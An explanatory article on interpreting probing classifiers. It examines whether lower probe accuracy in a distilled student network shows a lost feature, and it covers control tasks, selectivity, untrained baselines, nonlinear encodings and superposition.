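# Does a drop in probe accuracy show that a neural network has lost a feature?

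## What is a probe, and what would it mean for a feature to be lost?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network. If a probe can tell French text from other text using only the activations, then the activations contain information about the text's language. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still ranks probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations.

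Researchers also conclude that a network lacks a property when a probe for that property does worse on that network than on another. The question of what a network has lost comes up whenever someone shrinks, retrains or edits it.

### French text in a wide teacher and a narrow student

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the representation. The length of this list is the width, d. A feature is a property of the input that the representation may encode.

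In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained several small language models, the students, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This kind of training is called distillation. The teacher is Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 405 million parameters. The narrowest student has the same depth and vocabulary but a width of 128 and 18 million parameters. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. Training compares only these outputs and does not push the student's hidden layers to resemble the teacher's, so there is no reason to expect the seventh coordinate of a hidden layer to mean the same thing in both models.

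Sarkar and Deka then tested both networks for the feature "is this text French?". They ran 2,000 French texts and 2,000 others from The Pile, a large public collection of text, through each network. For each text, they averaged the layer-12 representations over all tokens to get a single point, with 1,024 dimensions for the teacher and 128 for the student. They fitted one probe to the teacher's points and a new one to the student's, because a probe with 1,024 weights can't be applied to a list of 128 numbers. The teacher's probe scored 99.4% and the student's 98.9%.

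### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the representation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The logistic function then squeezes this score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is French. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when z exceeds zero, so a flat boundary separates the texts the probe classifies as French from the rest. A feature is linearly decodable if a flat boundary can separate texts that have it from texts that don't. Including the offset, the teacher's probe has 1,025 numbers to fit and the student's has 129.

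Fitting means choosing the weights and the offset to make the cross-entropy small. For a French text the cross-entropy is −ln p, and for any other text it is −ln(1 − p). A French text has a cross-entropy of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex for a linear probe, so the fitting can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. They also keep the fitting from changing the network.

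A probe can memorise some of its training examples, so its accuracy should be measured on texts it has never seen. Sarkar and Deka trained each probe on 3,200 texts (80%) and tested it on the other 800. Accuracy is the share of test texts the probe gets right. Since half of the texts are French, guessing gets about 50%. The teacher's probe got about 795 of the 800 right and the student's got about 791, a drop of four texts.

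According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019), a probing experiment tests whether a representation has features that predict a property, and whether a chosen family of functions, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use those features to predict the property on held-out examples better than it could from a baseline representation. A poor result can come from any part of this, and only the first part concerns whether the information is there at all.

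### Four things "lost" can mean

Suppose the student's probe had scored 70%, and someone said that the student had lost the feature. They might mean that the feature was erased, so that no information about it remained. The student would then give French and other texts the same representations, or mix them so thoroughly that no method, however complex, could tell them apart better than by guessing.

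A weaker claim is that the feature is no longer linearly decodable. The information is still in the representation, but no weighted sum with a threshold can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with limited computation can learn almost nothing from them.

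A still weaker possibility is that the feature is linearly decodable but this probe missed it. Perhaps 3,200 training texts were too few, or the training texts came from newspapers and the test texts from chat logs. Different values for the probe's 129 numbers would have worked. The failure is then in the experiment, and it is a mistake to call it a loss in the network.

Finally, the feature may be readable but unused, because the later layers no longer act on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim that a representation forms and the claim that it is used as logically separate, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation one of its principles. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this. In a test with about 50 candidate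 answers, a linear probe on the final layer picked out the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, which is 37 times the rate of chance.

A probe score doesn't measure this last kind of loss, since it can stay at 99% after the network has stopped using the feature. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the information that the probe found and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that probe accuracy was a poor predictor of that effect. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies another method to models that control robots. This method shifts the representation along the probe's weights until the probe outputs a different value, then checks whether the robot's actions change to match.

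### Rotating, bending and merging

An example with just four points in a plane can show how erasure differs from the milder cases. A network of width 2 might place two English texts at (−2, 4) and (2, 4) and two French texts at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A probe with the score z = 2.5 − y, where y is the second coordinate, classifies all four correctly.

If we now rotate the plane a quarter turn anticlockwise, the frozen probe (the old probe, applied unchanged) labels every text French, and its accuracy falls to 50%. A refitted probe, trained again on the new positions, classifies all four texts correctly, because the rotation changed only the direction that separates French texts from the others.

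Bending the space has a larger effect. If we subtract the square of the first coordinate from the second, all four points land on one horizontal line, with first coordinates −2, −1, 1 and 2 and the French texts between the English ones. No straight line now separates the two languages, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four texts correctly. But a curved boundary still separates them perfectly, and adding the square back undoes the bend.

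Merging, by contrast, makes classification errors unavoidable. If we keep only the sign of the first coordinate, each French text ends up at the same point as an English one, so any classifier gives both the same label and gets one of them wrong.

| Change to the plane | Frozen probe | Best refitted linear probe | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Rotated | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
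| Bent | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Merged | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The frozen probe scores 50% in all three altered planes, but only one of them has lost any information. Even merging texts removes the feature only when the texts have different labels. For example, dropping the first coordinate reduces the width from 2 to 1. The two French texts become indistinguishable from each other, and so do the two English ones, but French and English stay as far apart as before. A narrower representation can therefore lose a lot of information and still keep the feature intact.

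### The data processing inequality

The general rule behind the example is that nothing computed from a signal alone can contain more information about the world than the signal did. This is called the data processing inequality. Processing can lose information, but reversible processing, such as the rotation and the bend, keeps all of it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that a probe gives a lower bound on the information in a representation but no upper bound. Suppose the feature is whether a text is French, and half the texts are. There is then one bit of uncertainty about the feature before the probe is used. If the probe's average cross-entropy on fresh texts is 0.05 bits, the representation must hold at least 0.95 bits about the feature. If the cross-entropy is a full bit, the lower bound is zero, which is true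 of any representation. A probe's failure is therefore much weaker evidence that a feature is absent than its success is that the feature is present.

Linear decodability does not obey the inequality. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained image network and fed it handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, even though layers with random weights cannot add information about which digit is in the picture. Xu and colleagues build a theory on this observation. They define usable information as the uncertainty that the best predictor in some limited family can remove. Processing can increase this quantity, as decrypting a message does, and can also reduce it without erasing any information.

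Language models seem almost never to give two different texts the same representation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, the family that includes Pythia and most other language models. For any two different texts, the gap between their final representations is a smooth (technically, real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random weights have probability zero of falling in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the gap is not zero. Random starting weights therefore give the two texts different representations with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead to weights that make the representations equal. The proof holds at any finite width, including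 128 and 1,024. In about five billion comparisons between pairs of texts, they found no two with the same representation. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error from the layer activations of GPT-2 Small.

If every text has its own representation, a big enough lookup table could list which representations come from French texts. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason.

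That conclusion is slightly too strong in practice. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no merged inputs at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. The theorem is also about the representation of the last token, while Sarkar and Deka averaged over all tokens, so it does not strictly cover their points. Even distinct points can lie too close together for any realistic classifier to separate.

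A bigger problem with defining loss as erasure is that, if a network keeps nearly everything about its input, knowing that a particular piece of information is there tells us little about the network. Hewitt remarks that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images just because a classifier can learn from its photographs. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, and recommend that researchers study how easy the information is to extract. Erasure is the most extreme meaning of loss, and probably the least useful one for comparing a teacher with a student.

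Sarkar and Deka argue that a narrow student permanently loses the features that exceed its capacity, because the data processing inequality guarantees they cannot come back. The inequality does guarantee this for anything the student's hidden layer has erased, but it cannot show that anything was erased. It also doesn't apply between the teacher's representation and the student's, because the student computes its representation from the text, not from the teacher's representation. Their case for loss therefore has to rest on a separate argument about superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

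### "Accuracy fell, so the feature is gone"

Researchers have inferred missing features from low probe accuracy almost since probing began. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018 that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion a year earlier, but added in parentheses that the information might be encoded in a way that isn't useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now gives two possible explanations for a low score, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

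Two accuracy scores are still not enough to show that a network has lost a feature, because a drop between them may have other causes. The higher score may have come more from the probe's capacity to memorise, which selectivity measures, than from the representation. The feature may have moved into a form that no linear probe can read, or may overlap with others in superposition. The narrower representation gives the probe fewer coordinates to work with. The class balance may differ between the two tests, and the data or the representation may have shifted since the probe was trained.

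## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself?

A probe can score well by memorising which label usually goes with which word. It then needs the representation only to identify the word. If one network makes words easier to identify than another, its probe may score higher even when both networks encode the feature equally well.

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of a few dozen other categories. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) distinguishes two ways the probe can succeed. It can find something in the representation that corresponds to being a noun, or it can identify the word and recall the label that word had in training. Recall alone can give high accuracy because most words nearly always have the same tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More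 Syntax Than Translation Does*, gave every word the tag it had most often in the training data and got 89.9% of the test words right without using a network.

Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this, because most of their words also appeared in the probe's training data. Researchers who study fixed word vectors can train a probe on some words and test it on others. This is harder with most current models, because a word's representation depends on its whole sentence, and any two large sets of sentences share most of their vocabulary. Scoring only the words that never appeared in training leaves mostly rare words in the test.

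### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring the memorisation instead. They gave the probe a second task, the control task, which it can solve only by memorising. The construction depends on the difference between a word type, such as "run", and its tokens, the individual places where "run" occurs. For part-of-speech tagging it goes as follows:

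1. List every word type in the dataset.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data.
3. Give every token of a type the tag that its type drew, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same representations with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences as usual.

For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". The control task assigns each word one random label, so "run" might be labeled "preposition" in both phrases, and "walk" might be labeled "adjective". Because the labels are random, nothing the probe learns about "run" helps it with "walk".

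On a control task, a probe can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data. If 95% of the test tokens are words from the training data, and the probe guesses 10% of the rest correctly, its best possible control accuracy is 95.5%.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, where the labels are arbitrary. Low selectivity means the probe could have reached a similar score on the real task by memorising, though it doesn't prove that the probe did so.

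### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers of LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a state forward from each word to the next. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences of hand-labelled newspaper text. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of the test words correctly and got 71.2% of the control labels right, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points.

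They also tried probes with hidden layers of 1,000 units, which can learn curved boundaries between classes. Adding one hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and on the control task by 21.6 points.

| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
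| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In the dependency task, the probe has to pick out the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". The control version gives each word type one of three random rules: always point to yourself, to the first word or to the last word. The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. (The paper's running text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but according to the paper's own table that figure belongs to the same probe trained with dropout.)

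Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71.2% on labels that have nothing to do with language, so using a linear probe doesn't guarantee that the score reflects the representation.

Hewitt and Liang then tried limiting the probes. On part-of-speech tagging, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. On dependency edges, training on less data lowered real accuracy too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked better there. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

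Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of limiting probes at the time. On part-of-speech tagging, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probes, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two, although it helped the linear and bilinear probes. Researchers normally use dropout to close the gap between training and test accuracy. But if a probe memorises a word's label in training, that label works just as well when the word appears in a test sentence, so there may be no gap to close.

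The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The one-hidden-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". The linear probe was better on names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the one-hidden-layer probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the one-hidden-layer probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself, in which case those labels came partly from the probe.

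Linear probes remain more selective than probes with a hidden layer on newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Probes with a hidden layer were usually a little more accurate than linear probes at identifying a word's dictionary form, but less selective.

The choice of probe remains unsettled. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all their probes for selectivity, one with hidden layers was still the most accurate on dependency edges, so a bilinear probe misses some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. Pimentel and colleagues argue on information-theoretic grounds for using the most powerful probe available. Belinkov notes that several studies ranked representations the same way with simple and complex probes, but that the ranking can flip when researchers compare selectivity instead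 of accuracy.

### A lower score from easier memorisation elsewhere

Such a flip happened between ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and Liang found, as several earlier studies had, that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they also found that selectivity is higher in the second. Accuracy alone would naturally suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The control column here is accuracy minus selectivity.

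| Linear probe, part of speech | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Real accuracy falls by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second, while control accuracy falls by 6.0 points. The second layer is further from the input, and word identity seems to be harder to read from it. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so this alone could lower real accuracy.

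Suppose two layers encode part of speech equally well, and a probe using only this information would tag 960 of 1,000 words correctly. In the first layer, the probe can also identify many words and memorise their tags, which lets it get 12 of the remaining 40 right. In the second layer, words are harder to identify, so it gets only 6 of the 40 right. Accuracy then falls from 97.2% to 96.6% only because the probe can memorise less, not because the second layer has lost information about part of speech.

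Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis, and their results don't prove it. Selectivity rises whenever accuracy on the control task falls faster than accuracy on the real task, so a layer that lost a little information about parts of speech and a lot about word identity would also become more selective. Higher selectivity is therefore not a sign that a layer has more information about parts of speech. A better test would compare the layers on words like "run" that are often nouns and often verbs, where knowing the word isn't enough to determine the tag.

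Larger drops can have the same problem. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the first layer to 84.5% on the second. Its control accuracy fell nearly as much, from 83.0% to 78.3%. (Selectivity fell from 6.7 to 6.2, an exception to the paper's statement that the second layer was more selective with every probe.) Arbitrary facts about words had also become harder to extract, so the five-point drop in real accuracy doesn't by itself show that the second layer had lost some grammar.

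### Untrained networks

A control task fits the probe to the same representation with different labels. Another kind of baseline uses the original labels but fits the probe to a network of the same shape with random weights. The probe's accuracy on this random network cannot come from anything the trained network learned.

Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs. They trained some as language models, some to translate and some on other tasks, and left others untrained, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to tag parts of speech, using all of the labelled sentences, a tenth of them or a hundredth. These are the accuracies on the first layer, for a language model trained in both reading directions on 63 million sentences and for an untrained network:

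| Probe training data | Trained language model | Untrained network | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.0 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

Probes on the trained network were only 2.9 points more accurate than probes on the untrained network when given all the training data, but 20.3 points more accurate when given 1% of it. With that 1%, probes on the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. The gap also grew with a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags, from about 8 points to about 22.

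Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away from the current one. Probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. Random weights preserve the words well, and a probe with enough examples can learn the tags from those words. With a trained network, a probe can recover the grammar after seeing only a few hundred sentences.

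A probe's accuracy on an untrained network includes what the probe learns from real patterns in the input, while its accuracy on a control task does not. For example, many English words ending in "-ed" are past-tense verbs, and a probe can learn this if the representation preserves spelling. The pattern doesn't help in the control task, because "walked" and "jumped" have unrelated labels.

The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained LSTM on top of the trained word vectors that ELMo builds from each word's letters. A linear probe on this LSTM identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points below the result for ELMo's second layer. By that comparison, training had added almost no part-of-speech information to the second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained LSTM and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe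 relied more on word identity in the untrained network and more on learned grammar in ELMo.

Probes of untrained networks also score surprisingly well outside language. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested how well probes could predict chemical properties, such as drug-likeness, from a network that designs molecules. On 32,054 molecules, an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every property, and the scores for drug-likeness were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probes were insensitive to what it had learned. A difference between two of their scores would therefore be poor evidence about learned chemistry.

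Cutting the probe's training data does not always separate trained from untrained networks as it did for Zhang and Bowman. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared six pretrained models of brain-wave recordings with randomly initialised copies. For three of the six, the random copy classified sleep stages at least as well as the pretrained model. Cutting the labels to 10% widened the gap between pretrained and random by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained model was ahead in only 2 of those.

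The same experiments show that one random network isn't enough for a baseline, since two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in one case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a statistical test of whether a trained network's result stands out from those of randomised networks of the same design. Its title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. Similarly, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

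Comparing a teacher with a student requires probing several untrained networks of each one's shape, because an untrained network's score may depend on its width. If neither trained network scores better than its untrained counterparts, a drop in accuracy from teacher to student is not evidence that the student lost something the teacher had learned.

### Random labels must belong to something that recurs

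A control task works only if the items given random labels appear in both the training and the test data. Unlike word types, whole sentences usually don't, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences.

Suppose we label each of the 4,000 texts in Sarkar and Deka's experiment "French" or "not French" by tossing a coin, then train the French probe on 3,200 of them and test it on the other 800. The label of each test text is independent of the text and of everything in the training set, so any answer the probe gives has a 50% chance of being right. This is true whether the probe has 129 adjustable numbers or a billion, so we can't use its test accuracy to measure how much it memorises.

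Selectivity would then be about 49.4 points for the teacher (99.4 − 50) and 48.9 for the student (98.9 − 50). The difference is still half a point, but in practice it would be less reliable than the difference in accuracy, because chance moves a coin-toss score on 800 texts by about 1.8 points either way, more than three times the half-point drop.

Researchers often run this kind of control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-class task and tested probes on thirteen models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Probe accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341, close to one third, on the shuffled ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe isn't simply separating arbitrary classes, but any probe would score about one third on the shuffled labels if the examples don't repeat. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) also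 calls permuted labels a control task, and correctly gives chance as the expected score. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a benchmark one of four answers at random and reported selectivity above 25 points. If no question is in both the training and the test portion, control accuracy should be about 25%, so this result amounts to an accuracy above 50% on the real answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. That description fits a label for each word type and a new label for each sentence equally well, so the two are easy to confuse.

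*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases in one set of experiments, on Pythia-1B and Pythia-410M (the teacher in Sarkar and Deka's study). For part-of-speech tags and similar properties, the training and test sets shared word types, so the control probe could memorise. In another group of tasks, the probe predicted how common a word or short sequence of words is, and no test sequence occurred in the training set. The control probe did worse on these tasks than always guessing the average would, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score.

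When whole inputs never repeat, it may be possible to assign random labels to a part that does. To study subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues used the opening words of sentences up to the verb and had the probe predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. No opening appeared in both training and test data, but many of the openings' final words did, so Wang and colleagues assigned each final word a random label. For the French probe, one could assign each website a random label and include texts from every site in both sets.

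The choice of identity matters because selectivity measures only memorisation of that identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. Their probe predicted from a single state whether copying it would produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. A control based on word types is not designed to catch this, so they gave each position a random label.

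Averaged over 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe had an AUC of 0.836 and the control had 0.615, a selectivity of 0.221. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe could learn only how often each position succeeds. Its AUC was 0.552. Position alone explains little of the probe's performance, but this control doesn't rule out that the probe used something else, such as the wording of the step.

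The word identity that a control task treats as a nuisance is sometimes nearly the same as the feature. When Li and Subramani probed for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), linear probes scored between 80% and 100% in the early layers of English models, yet selectivity was close to zero. They attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the written word nearly determines its dictionary form, so a probe that identifies the word and recalls the answer has solved the task, and near-zero selectivity here doesn't mean that the representation lacks the feature.

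Selectivity can be negative even for a feature that the network is learning. Wang and colleagues found this for the length of a word's grammatical link and the word's depth in the sentence's tree. Both depend on the rest of the sentence, which is harder to read out than the word itself. Selectivity was below zero at every stage of training they checked, but it rose steadily.

### Adding a control for surface differences

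When a property belongs to a whole text, the probe can use any visible difference between the two groups of texts, which may be easier than memorising. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, ran into this problem while trying to detect contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. The probe has to distinguish suspect questions from questions the model supposedly never saw. If the two sets differ in topic or style, it can do this even when the model has no memory of the suspect questions.

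Braun therefore uses a control with two parts. One replaces the labels with random ones and reruns the entire analysis. Braun doesn't treat this as a measure of the probe's capacity. A score above chance means that there is a leak, for example because test examples influenced how the analysis scaled the data. The other part is the strongest classifier that Braun could build from the surface differences between the sets. Its inputs include:

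- the average of the model's token embeddings, taken before any layer has processed them
- counts of sequences of three to five characters
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to a separate model that hasn't seen the questions

Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy, with both averaged over the two classes.

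The French probe would probably do badly by this standard. French and English differ so much in their letters and common words that a classifier based on character sequences should separate them almost perfectly. If so, scores of 99.4% and 98.9% are very weak evidence about what either network computed.

Subtracting a surface classifier's accuracy from a probe's can leave a large excess simply because the surface classifier is poor. Braun found this in simulations where the model had no memory of the suspect questions. A test based on the largest excess across layers wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 98.8% of the time with 1,200. The added features made the surface classifier worse because it had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. Its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the excess grew accordingly.

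Braun compared layers using weights that add up to zero, so that the surface classifier's accuracy cancels out. It also cancels out when we compare a teacher and a student network, if the classifier uses only the text and so has the same accuracy N for both. If the teacher's probe has accuracy T and the student's has accuracy S, the difference in their excess over N is (T − N) − (S − N) = T − S, which is the original drop. A surface control can therefore show that neither score is much higher than N, but it doesn't account for the difference between them. Untrained baselines and control tasks with recurring labels can help with that, because their scores are specific to each network.

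## Can a linear probe miss a feature that is still there?

A probe's score can also understate what a representation contains. Suppose two coordinates each take the value 1 or −1, and a text is French exactly when they differ, so the feature is the exclusive-or of the two coordinates. French texts sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), opposite corners of a square, and all other texts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

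Neither coordinate is informative alone, since half of the texts with a first coordinate of 1 are French and half aren't. Minimising the cross-entropy sets both weights and the offset of a linear probe to zero, so the probe outputs p = 0.5 for every text and does no better than guessing. (A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four points correctly, but its cross-entropy is higher.)

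A probe with two hidden units classifies every text correctly. One unit computes max(0, h₁ − h₂) and the other computes max(0, h₂ − h₁). Their sum is 2 for French texts and 0 for the rest, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The representation therefore holds the full bit of information about the feature, even though the linear probe recovers none of it.

### Exclusive-ors and curves in trained networks

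Lee and colleagues describe a natural example, in which researchers trained a small GPT model on records of Othello games and tried to read the colour of each stone from its hidden layers. Linear probes for "black or white" were only 62–75% accurate, while those for "mine or yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, were 99% accurate. Because the players alternate, colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. Anyone who had tried only the colour probes might have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

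Some networks represent features along curves. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so a linear probe limited to the circle's plane could distinguish weekends from weekdays, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tested for such cases without training a probe. Their method merges points with the same label into clusters, as long as no cluster overlaps one with a different label. If each label ends up with a single cluster, flat boundaries can separate the labels. For 17 part-of-speech tags, they got 17 clusters on four of the five networks they tried but 1,487 on RoBERTa-large. Although RoBERTa-large failed this strict test of linearity, a linear classifier trained on its representations still fitted 99.97% of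 the training examples.

### Superposition and interference

Features in superposition must overlap, because at most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another. A probe for one feature therefore also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the representation is the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear estimate of f₁ explains half of its variance, however rare the features are. Setting negative values of h to zero gives an estimate that explains 99% of the variance when p is 1%. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent.

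Their example is about estimating a value, but the French probe only has to answer yes or no. A linear probe that answers "yes" when h exceeds 0.5 is wrong about f₁ only when both features are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if p is 1%. A linear probe can therefore do poorly or very well on the same representation, depending on whether we score its estimates of the value or its yes-or-no answers.

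A threshold helps less when many features interfere. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a random direction of length 1, and every input activates eight of them. The representation is the sum of the eight active directions:

h = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₈

To look for a feature with direction a, the probe computes the dot product a·h by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The feature contributes 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't. Every other active feature adds the dot product of its own direction with a. For random directions, that dot product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, so eight other active features add interference with a standard deviation of √(8/d).

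We can put the threshold at 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. At d = 128 the standard deviation is 0.25, so the threshold is two standard deviations above zero. Normally distributed interference exceeds the threshold 2.3% of the time, so the probe is right on about 97.7% of inputs without the feature. It is right on 98.4% of inputs with the feature, because only seven other features interfere. At d = 1,024 the standard deviation is 0.088, and the probe is wrong on fewer than one input in 100 million.

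| Width d | Standard deviation of interference | Accuracy when the feature is absent | False alarms per input, over all 992 absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.35 | 92.1% | 78 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 99.8% | 2.3 |
| 512 | 0.13 | 99.997% | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.09 | nearly 100% | 0.00001 |

Each probe loses about two points of accuracy when the width falls from 1,024 to 128, although the narrow representation encodes the same 1,000 features in the same way. The drop for French in Sarkar and Deka's experiment was only half a point. The accuracy of a single probe can be misleading here, as the last column shows. At width 128, someone who ran all 1,000 probes on one input would get about 23 false alarms along with the eight features that are active.

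Vompa (2026) proves a bound for this kind of reading in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. With eight of 1,000 features active and no other noise, about 780 dimensions are enough to keep every reading within 0.5 of its true value with 99% probability. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width, total features and active features. The normal approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

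Replacing random feature directions with better-chosen ones would raise the probe's accuracy only slightly. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound which implies that the average squared overlap between 1,000 directions in 128 dimensions is at least 0.0068, compared with 0.0078 for random directions. Reaching that bound would raise accuracy from 97.7% to about 98.4%. Fitting the probe's weights freely, instead of using the feature's own direction, raises accuracy by about as much. Trained networks may do better by giving similar directions to features that often occur together, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", so that their interference helps.

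### What a sparse decoder can recover

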